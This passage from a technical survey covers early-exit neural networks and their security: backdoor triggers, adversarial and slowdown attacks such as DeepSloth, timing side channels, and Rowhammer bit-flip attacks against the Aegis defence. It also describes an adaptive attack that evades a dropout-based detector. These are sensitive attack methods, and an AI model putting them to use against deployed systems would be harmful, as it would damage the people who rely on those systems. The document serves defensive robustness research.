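Here p_i(c | x) is the probability that exit i assigns to class c, and q is the confidence threshold. Suppose q is 0.9. If the first exit assigns "cat" a probability of 0.6, the image continues to the next exit. If the second assigns "cat" 0.95, the network outputs "cat" and skips the remaining layers. A higher threshold sends more images deeper, which takes more computation but usually improves accuracy.

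*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) added six internal classifiers to standard networks, spaced roughly every 15% of the full computation, from 15% to 90%. The new classifiers can be trained alone, with the original weights frozen, or jointly with the rest of the network, which made the early answers more accurate. With joint training and at most half the usual computation, a VGG-16 network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for the original. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same limit lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 56.2%.

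### Exit shares on easy and hard datasets

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) measures confidence by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An image leaves the network at the first exit where the entropy is below a threshold. The table shows where test images left three networks.

| Network and dataset | First exit | Second exit | Last layer | Clean accuracy |
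|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 94.3% | none | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 13.8% | 44.7% | 79.2% |

The dataset is not the only reason for these differences. The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same accuracy but differ by 24 points at the first exit. Teerapittayanon and colleagues set each network's thresholds separately, and ResNet-110's first exit comes after only two of its 110 layers.

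Kaya and colleagues measured how early each image could leave a network if it left at the first exit that classified it correctly. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images could leave before the last layer, compared with 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. This would save 73%, 55% and 40% of the computation, respectively. No real network can achieve these figures, because choosing exits this way requires the correct label, but they do show that harder datasets need more depth. The images that could leave first were typical examples of their class, while later ones often showed the subject partly hidden or zoomed out.

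### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" an image if it reaches the correct answer before the last layer. Often this only wastes computation, but sometimes the later layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The VGG-16 network classified 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly at its last layer, but at least one of its classifiers was right for 75% of them. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only 4 points. They suggest that later layers pick up fine details that can be misleading, such as the exposed top of a half-peeled banana, which led the network to answer "ice cream".

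Early exits recover only some of the correct early answers that later layers overturned. These answers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so most of these images don't pass the confidence threshold.

Overthinking can also help an attacker. In a backdoor attack, whoever trains the network teaches it to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. Kaya and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that labelled almost any image with a small white square as a dog. On images with the square, its fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, but its last layer only 12%. Early exits at a threshold of 0.8 raised the network's accuracy on these images to 84%. The attack was not adaptive, because the researchers added the exits after the backdoor was in place. An attacker who expected early exits could try to plant the backdoor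 in the early layers too.

### Do several exits make attacks harder?

An attack that fools one exit may not fool another, so the network might still classify an altered image correctly at a different exit. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compare a network with several exits to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. They argue that the multi-exit network could offer some of an ensemble's robustness with less computation, because its exits share most of their layers.

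They combined this idea with adversarial training, using three kinds of attack:

- A single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit.
- An average attack raises the average loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack makes a single attack for each exit and keeps the one that raises the average loss most.

Hu and colleagues trained every exit to classify both the original and the attacked image correctly. They then tested each network with all the single attacks, the average attack and the max-average attack, and reported the lowest robust accuracy. The table compares their best version, trained on max-average attacks, with adversarially trained single-exit networks. The attack budgets are the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

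| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, one exit → several | Robust accuracy, one exit → several | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCNN, MNIST | 99.5% → 99.5% | 96.3% → 96.4% | 34% |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% → 83.8% | 42.3% → 43.3% | 27% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% → 84.9% | 46.9% → 47.0% | 30% |

Early exits save substantial computation but barely improve robustness. On MNIST, the network classified only 12 more attacked digits correctly out of 10,000. Without adversarial training, exits gave no useful protection, and robust accuracy was 1.3% on MNIST and 0.01% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-38.

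Extra exits can make a network easier to attack. When Hu and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against attacks on its last exit, its accuracy was 96.7% under that attack but 60.5% when they attacked the first exit. With the same training, ResNet-38's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.7% to 5.6% when they attacked the second exit instead of the last. Training only against attacks on the last exit might therefore seem to give partial protection if tested only on MNIST, but it gives almost none on CIFAR-10.

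### Were the attacks adaptive?

The white-box attacks in *Triple Wins* were only partly adaptive, because they used the losses at every exit but ignored the rule that decides where an image exits. The average attack therefore uses some of its perturbation budget on exits the image may never reach. A stronger attack would pick one exit, produce a confident wrong prediction there, and keep the confidence at every earlier exit below the threshold.

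The scoring also favours the defence, because Hu and colleagues took the lowest accuracy under any one attack, whereas an attacker could try all of them on each image and use whichever worked. But they ran nine attacks on the ResNet-38 with several exits and only one attack on the single-exit version, which worked against the defence. The multi-exit version's one-point advantage also disappeared under FGSM, where the two versions scored 51.05% and 51.11%. These results support the claim that early exits can save computation without losing robustness, but not the claim that they make attacks harder.

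*NEO-KD* (2023) takes the opposite view of multiple exits, arguing that an attack on one tends to harm the others because they share layers. Its training method teaches the exits to make different mistakes. The paper compares five training methods under the average attack, scoring every exit on all test images. Hu and colleagues' method had an average robust accuracy across three exits of 92.8% on MNIST and 40.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% and 44.2% for *NEO-KD*. The same methods came first and last on both datasets, but the gap between them was 1.6 points on MNIST and 13.6 on CIFAR-10.

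Robust accuracy also varied more between exits on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Hu and colleagues' method gave 85.2% at the first exit and 97.2% at the last, while on CIFAR-10 the three exits were within four percentage points of each other. The researchers used a different type of network for each dataset, so the images may not explain the difference. An average across exits can still hide a weak first exit, which matters if most digits are classified there.

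### Making easy images slow

An attacker may want to waste computation instead of causing a wrong answer. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, found that ordinary attacks rarely waste computation. These attacks produce confident wrong answers, so the attacked images still exit early, sometimes earlier than the originals.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, pushes every internal classifier towards giving all classes the same probability. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

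Σ L(p_i(x + δ), u), summed over the early exits i, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.03,

where u gives each of m classes a probability of 1/m, and L measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If it succeeds, no early exit is confident enough to stop, and the image runs through every layer.

Hong and colleagues measured the savings with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 if nearly all images exit very early and 0 if none exit before the end. The table shows the score before and after the attack, with exit thresholds that keep accuracy within 5% of the network's best.

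| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSDNet (designed for early exits) | 0.89 → 0.06 | 0.64 → 0.06 |
| MobileNet | 0.83 → 0.01 | 0.42 → 0.02 |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.00 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 |

The attack removed at least 90% of the savings in every case. The easier dataset lost more because its savings had been larger. Hong and colleagues illustrated this with an MSDNet split between a small device and a remote server. The device sends the server only the images that don't leave at the first exit. Without an attack, it sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, and the delays averaged 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent almost all the images from both datasets, and both delays rose to about 11 milliseconds.

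DeepSloth usually causes wrong answers as well, but a modified version left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an efficacy of only 0.02, so monitoring accuracy might not reveal the attack. Making a separate perturbation for each image uses more of the attacker's computation than the victim's. Using a single perturbation for all images takes less computation, but it reduced VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 only from 0.77 to 0.62.

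Adversarial training helped only partly. The table shows VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, trained on different attacks.

| Training | Efficacy, clean images | Efficacy under DeepSloth | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD on all exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
| PGD on all exits | 0.53 | 0.32 | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% |

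Training on DeepSloth images preserved the most computational savings but gave little protection against wrong answers. Adding PGD images improved that protection but lost some of the savings, even on clean images. A defender who cares about both speed and correct answers therefore has to test both.

Hong and colleagues did not test MNIST. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists four attacks that make networks bypass early exits, including DeepSloth and two that interfere with training, but none of them used MNIST. Digits could lose the most savings, because so many of them leave at the first exit. But an adversarially trained MNIST network that ignores small pixel changes might also be harder to slow down, and finding out which effect is larger would require a direct test.

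### Is confidence a good reason to stop?

Even without an attacker, a confident early answer can be wrong. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that designers usually choose the confidence threshold for exiting early using a small set of sample images, and it may not suit the images the network later receives. Their method estimates how reliable each confidence score is and adjusts the threshold during use. It made networks 1.7 to 2.1 times faster with less than a 2% drop in performance. They designed it for natural changes in the inputs, which are easier to handle than changes chosen by an attacker.

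A common remedy is calibration, which adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration is not enough. The ideal rule would stop at an exit in two cases: when its answer is correct, or when neither it nor any later exit will be correct. Calibration deals only with the first case. If no exit can classify an image correctly, a well-calibrated network has low confidence at every exit and wastes the full computation on that image. In Kaya and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet example, every exit misclassified the same 25% of the images.

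Kubaty and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict when it is best to stop. Using a quarter of its full computation on CIFAR-100, MSDNet reached 71.4% accuracy with the original confidence scores, 71.9% after calibration and 73.3% with their method, although their method's scores were less well calibrated. A deliberately overconfident network also gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than a calibrated one. These tests used unmodified images, so they don't show whether their method would resist an attack like DeepSloth.

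Changing how the network learns may also help. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues, 2025) lets deeper exits influence training only on images that earlier exits fail to classify. The paper reports higher accuracy and less computation on Fashion-MNIST and on a set of aerial images of farmland, but not on CIFAR-10.

### Does the spread of exits affect accuracy on new images?

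Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, studied the gap between a network's error on the images used to build it and its error on new ones. Their bounds depend on the average exit depth and on the entropy of the exit distribution,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of images that leave at exit k. H is zero if every image leaves at the same exit, and largest if the images are spread evenly. By this formula, Teerapittayanon and colleagues' exit shares give about 0.22 for LeNet on MNIST, 0.84 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for ResNet-110. The MNIST figure is low partly because that network has only two exits.

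In Guo and colleagues' experiments with a six-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was 1.8 points when images exited at an average depth of 2.1, and 3.1 points at an average depth of 4.8. It was largest, at 3.8 points, when every image went to the last exit. H, which measures the spread of exits, was then zero, so that spread can't explain the gap by itself. The theory also assumes that new images come from the same source as the training images, which is not true of attacked images. Guo and colleagues leave bounds on robustness to future work.

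### What the response time reveals

Someone who can time a network's answers can often tell which exit an image used. Earlier studies found that this can reveal the predicted class, or whether the image is an adversarial example. Timing should reveal less on an easy dataset where almost every image leaves at the same exit. Choosing exits at random, an idea also used against bit-flip attacks on stored weights, would make the timing harder to interpret.

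*Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious risk, in which a dishonest cloud provider alters a network before supplying it. The provider can then use response times to infer private facts about the people in users' photographs, without seeing the photographs or the network's answers. In tests on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, the attack found 71% of the images that had the target property, and about 79% of the images it identified did have it. The alteration lowered the network's accuracy by less than 1.3%, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal it.

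## What happens to a random early-exit defence when the inputs are easy?

Aegis is a defence against bit-flip attacks, which damage a network's stored weights instead of changing its input. It draws a few exits at random each time the network runs, so the attacker can't predict which layer will give the answer. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of one attack from 97% to 20%, or to 38% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

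The random draw spreads answers evenly over the exits only if the images vary in difficulty. On MNIST, answers shift towards the early exits. A short calculation predicts this shift, and a student experiment observed it but did not test whether an attacker can exploit it. Except where noted, the attacks in this section change the stored weights.

### How a few flipped bits change an answer

To save memory, many networks store each weight as a small whole number and multiply it by a scale that the whole layer shares. With four bits, the stored number is

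v = −8b₄ + 4b₃ + 2b₂ + b₁,

where each b is 0 or 1. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, give the example of a weight of 5, stored as 0101. Flipping the first bit gives 1101, which is −3, so a single flip has reversed the weight's sign.

An attacker can flip bits in a computer's memory with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory stores bits as electrical charge in rows of tiny cells, and repeatedly accessing one row can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit changes. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the same machine as the network. Each flip can take tens or hundreds of seconds, so researchers measure how much work an attack takes by the number of bits it flips.

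In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) found that flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many networks, but flipping two well-chosen sign bits reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8%.

That is an untargeted attack, which aims to ruin the network's accuracy. A targeted attack produces one chosen wrong answer and leaves other answers mostly intact, so the victim is less likely to notice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, tested their defence against three targeted attacks:

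- TBT plants a backdoor by flipping bits in the last layer, so that the network assigns any image with a trigger to a chosen class.
- ProFlip also uses a trigger, but looks for the best bits to flip in every layer.
- TA-LBF flips bits in the last layer to make the network misclassify one particular image, without a trigger.

TBT and ProFlip therefore change both the stored weights and the image. Their trigger covers about a tenth of the image and is plainly visible, unlike the small perturbations in an adversarial example.

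### How Aegis works

Aegis attaches internal classifiers to the hidden layers of a trained network, as in an ordinary early-exit network, and keeps the original weights fixed. For each image, it draws q exits at random from the internal classifiers and the last layer, then checks them from shallowest to deepest. It stops at the first exit whose confidence exceeds a threshold τ and uses that exit's prediction. If no exit's confidence exceeds τ, it uses the prediction of the deepest exit drawn.

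Suppose q is 3 and the draw picks exits 2, 5 and 9. If exit 2 is confident, it gives the answer. If neither exit 2 nor exit 5 is confident, the image goes on to exit 9 and stops there, whether or not exit 9 is confident. Exits outside the draw are ignored, even if they would have been confident.

Ordinary early exits protect against flips in the last layer, because many images leave before reaching it. But an attacker who knows the network can see which exits the images use most and attack those. With fixed exits on CIFAR-100, more than 75% of images left a VGG-16 network through three exits. Wang and colleagues wanted every exit to handle a similar share of the images, so that the attacker would have to spread his flips over all of them.

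The second part of Aegis is training on simulated flips. Wang and colleagues copy the network and calculate how strongly each stored bit affects the loss. They flip the most influential bits in the copy, recalculate, and repeat. They then train the internal classifiers to give the correct label from the hidden layers of both the damaged copy and the intact network. The defender does not need to know which attack will come to do this training.

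### Results on photographs

Wang and colleagues let each attack flip up to 50 bits, which they estimate would take several hours on a real machine. The adaptive versions of the attacks took every exit into account when choosing which bits to flip. The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed early exits | Aegis | Fixed early exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
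|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 70.7% | 16.3% | 19.9% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| TA-LBF | 100.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| ProFlip | 96.9% | 47.3% | 19.8% | 74.2% | 38.4% |

Against the two original attacks on the last layer, Aegis did slightly worse than fixed exits, possibly because the random draw sometimes skips an image's first confident exit and the image goes on to the damaged last layer. Random exits do better than fixed ones when the attacker adapts, though adaptive TA-LBF still succeeded on most images.

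Most of the protection against ProFlip came from the random exits. When the network had these exits but wasn't trained on simulated flips, ProFlip succeeded 24.1% of the time, and its adaptive version 45.1%. Aegis lowered the network's clean accuracy by 1.3 points, from 92.8%, and increased its file size from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes.

Wang and colleagues also ran a non-adaptive TBT attack on real hardware, using a ResNet-32 trained on Tiny ImageNet. With ten bits flipped, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time without a defence and 2.0% of the time with Aegis. In simulations on CIFAR-100 with 500 flips, ten times the usual limit, the original ProFlip attack succeeded 58.3% of the time against Aegis on a VGG-16. Wang and colleagues say they aim to make attacks require more effort, rather than to make them impossible.

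### Which exits do easy images use?

The following calculation is not from the *Aegis* paper, but it follows directly from the paper's rule for choosing an exit. Suppose a network has ten exits, q is 3, and the image is so easy that every exit is confident. The image then leaves at the earliest exit drawn. Exit k is the earliest if the draw includes it and the other two exits come later, which has probability

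P(k) = C(10 − k, 2) / C(10, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 120 possible draws. Exit 1 is the earliest in 36 of them, exit 2 in 28 and exit 3 in 21, so the first three exits handle 71% of the images. Exits 9 and 10 are never used.

When images are so hard that no exit gives a confident prediction, they leave at the deepest of the randomly drawn exits. The skew then reverses, and the last three exits handle 71% of the images.

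The last column of the table describes a dataset of mixed difficulty. A tenth of the images first get a confident prediction at exit 1, another tenth at exit 2, and so on, and the predictions for each image stay confident at all later exits.

| Exit | Every exit confident | No exit confident | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
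| 4 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 23.3% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

When the images vary in difficulty, no exit handles more than 14% of them. The random draw is the same in all three columns, so the flatter distribution comes from this variation, which a dataset of nearly all easy images lacks.

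The share of easy images that leave through exit 1 also depends on q, the number of exits drawn. If all ten exits are confident, exit 1 gives the answer whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability q/10. Drawing eight exits would therefore send 80% of easy images out through exit 1. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues expect that setting q to 8 and lowering the confidence threshold to 0.7 would make most images leave through shallow layers, which would lower accuracy and let an adaptive attacker concentrate on those exits. They therefore tuned both settings for each dataset and network, drawing three to five exits and using thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95.

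### The Toronto study

In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a course project at the University of Toronto, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the defence on MNIST. They trained a ResNet-32 and a VGG-16, froze the weights, and added internal classifiers. They trained the classifiers in three ways: on ordinary digits, with Aegis's simulated bit flips, and on digits they had rotated, shifted, resized, blurred or partly erased.

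Saragih and colleagues attacked each network with ProFlip, using 50 flips, and counted how many digits left at each exit. Digits tended to leave early instead of spreading evenly across the exits, especially in the ResNet, which had fewer late exits than the VGG. The researchers suggest that the ResNet can classify digits with high confidence after only a few layers. They conclude that the uniform distribution in the original paper depends on a "fragile balancing act" between a rule that favours early exits and images that need later ones.

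They also measured accuracy in two tests that didn't change the weights. One applied random distortions to the test digits, such as rotation, blur and noise. The other used FGSM, the single-step attack on the input image. The table shows the results for the networks trained on MNIST.

| Network and training of its internal classifiers | ProFlip success rate | Accuracy on distorted digits | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
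|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, no internal classifiers | not given | 72.7% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-32, ordinary digits | 34.9% | 65.4% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-32, simulated flips | 22.4% | 78.1% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-32, altered digits | 11.5% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| VGG-16, no internal classifiers | not given | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16, ordinary digits | 11.6% | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| VGG-16, simulated flips | 14.5% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
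| VGG-16, altered digits | 12.0% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

On digits, ProFlip succeeded between 11.5% and 34.9% of the time. With simulated flips, which the full version of Aegis uses, its success rates on the two types of network were 22.4% and 14.5%. Wang and colleagues reported rates of 19.8% and 28.9% for the same two types on CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that Aegis works worse on digits.

Training on altered digits protected the ResNet against flipped weights better than simulated flips did, even though the training included no flipped weights. It also gave the highest accuracy on distorted digits, which is unsurprising because the training used five of the six kinds of distortion in the test.

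Adding exits made both networks more vulnerable to FGSM. Saragih and colleagues partly attribute this to the simulated flips, but on MNIST the networks trained with simulated flips did better under FGSM than those trained only on ordinary digits. Much of the added vulnerability therefore seems to come from the internal classifiers. FGSM is also a weak test. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that attacking a fixed set of exits can overstate how well such networks resist altered images.

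### How much does the Toronto study prove?

The study is good evidence that Aegis's exits can become skewed on MNIST, because Saragih and colleagues counted the exits directly and the calculation predicts a skew in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence about Aegis's security.

The paper gives no ProFlip success rate for an undefended network, so we can't tell from it how much protection Aegis added. Some of the success rates may also be close to what an attack with no effect would score. MNIST has ten classes, so that score would be about 10% if the count included digits that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

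The study also used only the original version of ProFlip, which chooses bits by their effect on the last layer. Early exits may make that attack look weak. If 71% of digits leave by exit 3, flips in deeper layers can't affect those digits. An attacker who expected easy inputs would flip bits in the early layers or in the first few internal classifiers. Saragih and colleagues suggest that knowing the type of data would help an attacker, but did not test this.

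Saragih and colleagues trained two further networks on CIFAR-10, but then trained and tested their internal classifiers on MNIST, so the name "CIFAR" is misleading. ProFlip succeeded against these networks between 10.6% and 15.2% of the time. All the attacked networks were classifying digits, so the study can't show whether Aegis works better on photographs. At most, it compares digit classifiers built on different frozen features. The features learned from photographs gave lower attack success rates for the ResNet with ordinary digits or simulated flips, but there was no clear pattern for the VGG.

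The measurements also vary between tests in ways that are hard to explain. The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and given simulated flips had 90.2% clean accuracy on MNIST in one test and 97.5% in another. Random exits could cause some of this variation, but the original ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which had no internal classifiers and so no random exits, also scored 84.6% in one test and 73.8% in the other. Differences of a few points between training methods are therefore not reliable.

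### Attacking the early layers

Wang and colleagues tested adaptive ProFlip when it was restricted to the network's first three hidden layers, but only on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the restricted attack succeeded 40.5% of the time against the ResNet and 49.5% against the VGG, compared with 38.4% and 43.6% when it could target any layer.

They conclude that attacking shallow layers is not an effective way around Aegis, because later layers often undo the intended effect. But the attack restricted to shallow layers did better than the original ProFlip in six of the eight combinations of network and dataset. The largest increase was from 34.5% to 51.7%, for a VGG-16 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The restricted attack was also much easier to notice, because it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 28 points, compared with about 2 for the original.

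Neither team tested an early-layer attack on a dataset whose images mostly exit early. On MNIST, the attacker would need to control fewer exits and could put more flips into each. If he put 50 flips into the first three internal classifiers instead of spreading them over ten, each would get about 17 instead of five. Those three would handle 71% of easy images, compared with 30% under a uniform distribution. But digits are easy to tell apart, so each classifier might need more damage before it gave the chosen wrong answer.

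Results on the four photographic datasets are only weak evidence of which effect is stronger. CIFAR-10 was the easiest of the four by clean accuracy. With the VGG, all three adaptive attacks succeeded most often on CIFAR-10. With the ResNet, adaptive TA-LBF had a success rate of 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 10.2% and 26.4% on the others, but adaptive TBT and adaptive ProFlip did not have their highest success rates on CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so difficulty may not explain the differences in attack success.

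A defender could probably fix the skew on MNIST. If Aegis drew only one exit per image, each exit would handle the same share, however easy the images were. On photographs, this would hurt accuracy, because Aegis would often have to use a low-confidence answer from a shallow classifier. On digits, the shallow classifiers are accurate, so the loss should be small. Wang and colleagues tested two, three and four exits per image on CIFAR-10, but did not test one. Saragih and colleagues do not report retuning the settings for MNIST, so what they observed may result from settings chosen for photographs rather than from an unavoidable weakness.

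Even spreading images uniformly across the exits would not protect the layers that all the exits share. A flip before the first internal classifier can affect every image, whichever exit the image takes. Training on simulated flips has to protect those layers.

### Attacks since Aegis

Several later attacks need fewer flips. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit in a network with full-precision weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a way to do the same in networks with whole-number weights, the kind on which Wang and colleagues tested Aegis. Raising the number of flips an attack needs gives less security if that number starts at one, although a single well-placed flip might still miss many of Aegis's random exits.

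An attacker who knows which bits to flip may not be able to flip them in real memory. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips other bits nearby, which can spoil the backdoor. Their attack first maps the weak cells in a particular chip, then places pages of the network's weights where the resulting flips, including the accidental ones, have the effect the attacker wants. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three memory chips, it succeeded close to 90% of the time and kept clean accuracy above 83%. Some earlier simulations, including those used to test Aegis, let ProFlip choose any bits and therefore gave the attacker more freedom than real hardware does.

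Other attacks show how far damage to the shared early layers can spread. Galil and colleagues tested this kind of damage in ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. In many networks, a damaged early filter sends wrong information to everything that follows, which in Aegis would include most or all of the exits.

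*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier way to carry out this kind of attack. Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants added to a layer's outputs. The expected squared change in the class scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical group of biases as for one in a typical group of weights. The attacker can therefore accept a flip in almost any bit of these groups, without knowing the weights. In simulations where the attacker could place the flips freely, at least 81.5% of attacks on each of ten models reduced accuracy to the level of always guessing the most common class.

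These last two attacks are untargeted, which is not the main threat Aegis was designed for. Wang and colleagues did test one untargeted attack, which used the network's gradients to search for damaging bits. Aegis raised the number of flips this attack needed from 20 to 96 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Neither Galil and colleagues nor Abumandour and colleagues report attacking Aegis, so its resistance to their methods is unknown.

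An attacker can also target the program code that runs the network instead of the weights. Defences built into the model don't protect this code, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attack it by flipping a bit in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes similar attacks, needing 1.4 flips on average, on networks converted into standalone programs. Aegis can't be used in such programs because the software that produces them doesn't support random exits.

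### Defences that do not depend on the input

Other defences protect the stored weights directly, so their protection doesn't depend on whether an image is easy. Velčický and colleagues store each weight as a longer code, chosen so that changing one valid value into another takes many bit flips. In their example, turning 5 into −3 takes seven flips instead of one. The codes need at least 50% more memory, but they leave the network's answers unchanged.

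*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) randomises where the weights sit in memory. It inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged, along with units whose weights are all zero. These shift the real weights to new addresses without affecting the output, so an attacker who aims at the old addresses hits more or less random bits. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, this reduced the success rate of the TBT attack to 8.1% and that of TA-LBF to 1.9%.

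The paper lists higher rates for Aegis, 19.9% and 6.3%. These exactly match the figures Wang and colleagues had published, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. In an adaptive test, Yan and colleagues also let the attacker flip neighbouring bits, and most success rates stayed low. But the defence relies on random flips being harmless, and Abumandour and colleagues' attack succeeds because flips in some small groups of numbers are harmful. They did not test that attack against this defence.

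*BARE-AI* (2026) takes a different approach, using performance monitors built into the hardware to protect against bit flips.

The table lists the main data used in the work on weight attacks for which the datasets are known.

| Work | Type | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Defence | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Velčický and colleagues | Defence | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
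| Yan and colleagues | Defence | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, ImageNet |
| Galil and colleagues | Attack | ImageNet and other photographs, language tasks |
| Roy and colleagues | Attack | CIFAR-10 |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Attack | CIFAR-10, photographs with and without people, spoken commands, exam questions |

MNIST does not appear in the table, so researchers in this field rarely make the mistake of testing only on digits. But they also have little evidence about how defences such as Aegis perform on very easy inputs. A factory camera that photographs the same few parts against a plain background could produce the same skew as MNIST.

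*Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a way to defend language models without retraining them. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that no existing defence is designed for targeted attacks on agents (language models that carry out tasks), because earlier defences focused on image classifiers or untargeted attacks.

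## Do randomised defences help more on natural images than on digits?

A randomised defence makes a fresh random choice each time the network runs, for example by adding noise to the image or switching off some of the network's units. Several of these defences have blocked more attacks on photographs than on digits, the reverse of the usual pattern. But most of those results come from attacks that weren't designed to handle the randomness. An attacker who accounts for it can usually still fool a classifier of photographs with changes too small to see.

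The main exception is randomised smoothing, which has a mathematical guarantee. It doesn't help more on photographs than on digits, because digits stay recognisable under much more noise. Aegis also uses randomness, but it defends against flipped bits in the stored weights, while all the attacks in this section change the input image.

### The dropout detector

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, usually only during training. Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed kernel density estimation, left it on while the network classified images. They expected a clean image to get the same label whichever units were off, and an adversarial example to get varying labels. Their detector runs the network L times, takes the class probabilities F_r(x) from each run r, and computes

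U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ F_r(x)‖².

U is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. It is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give another class a probability of 1. The detector rejects any image whose U is above a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks, with false alarms on less than 1% of clean images. When they used their own attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

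Their first adaptive attack treated the detector's output as one more class score, as they had done against other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to U, which depends on the network's probabilities rather than its raw scores, so no single constant c could balance the attack's two aims. They then drew K versions of the network with different units switched off, and added up the usual attack loss ℓ over all of them:

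ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓ_j(x′), summed over j from 1 to K.

If all K versions assign an image to the chosen wrong class, the next random version probably will too, so the runs agree and U stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10.

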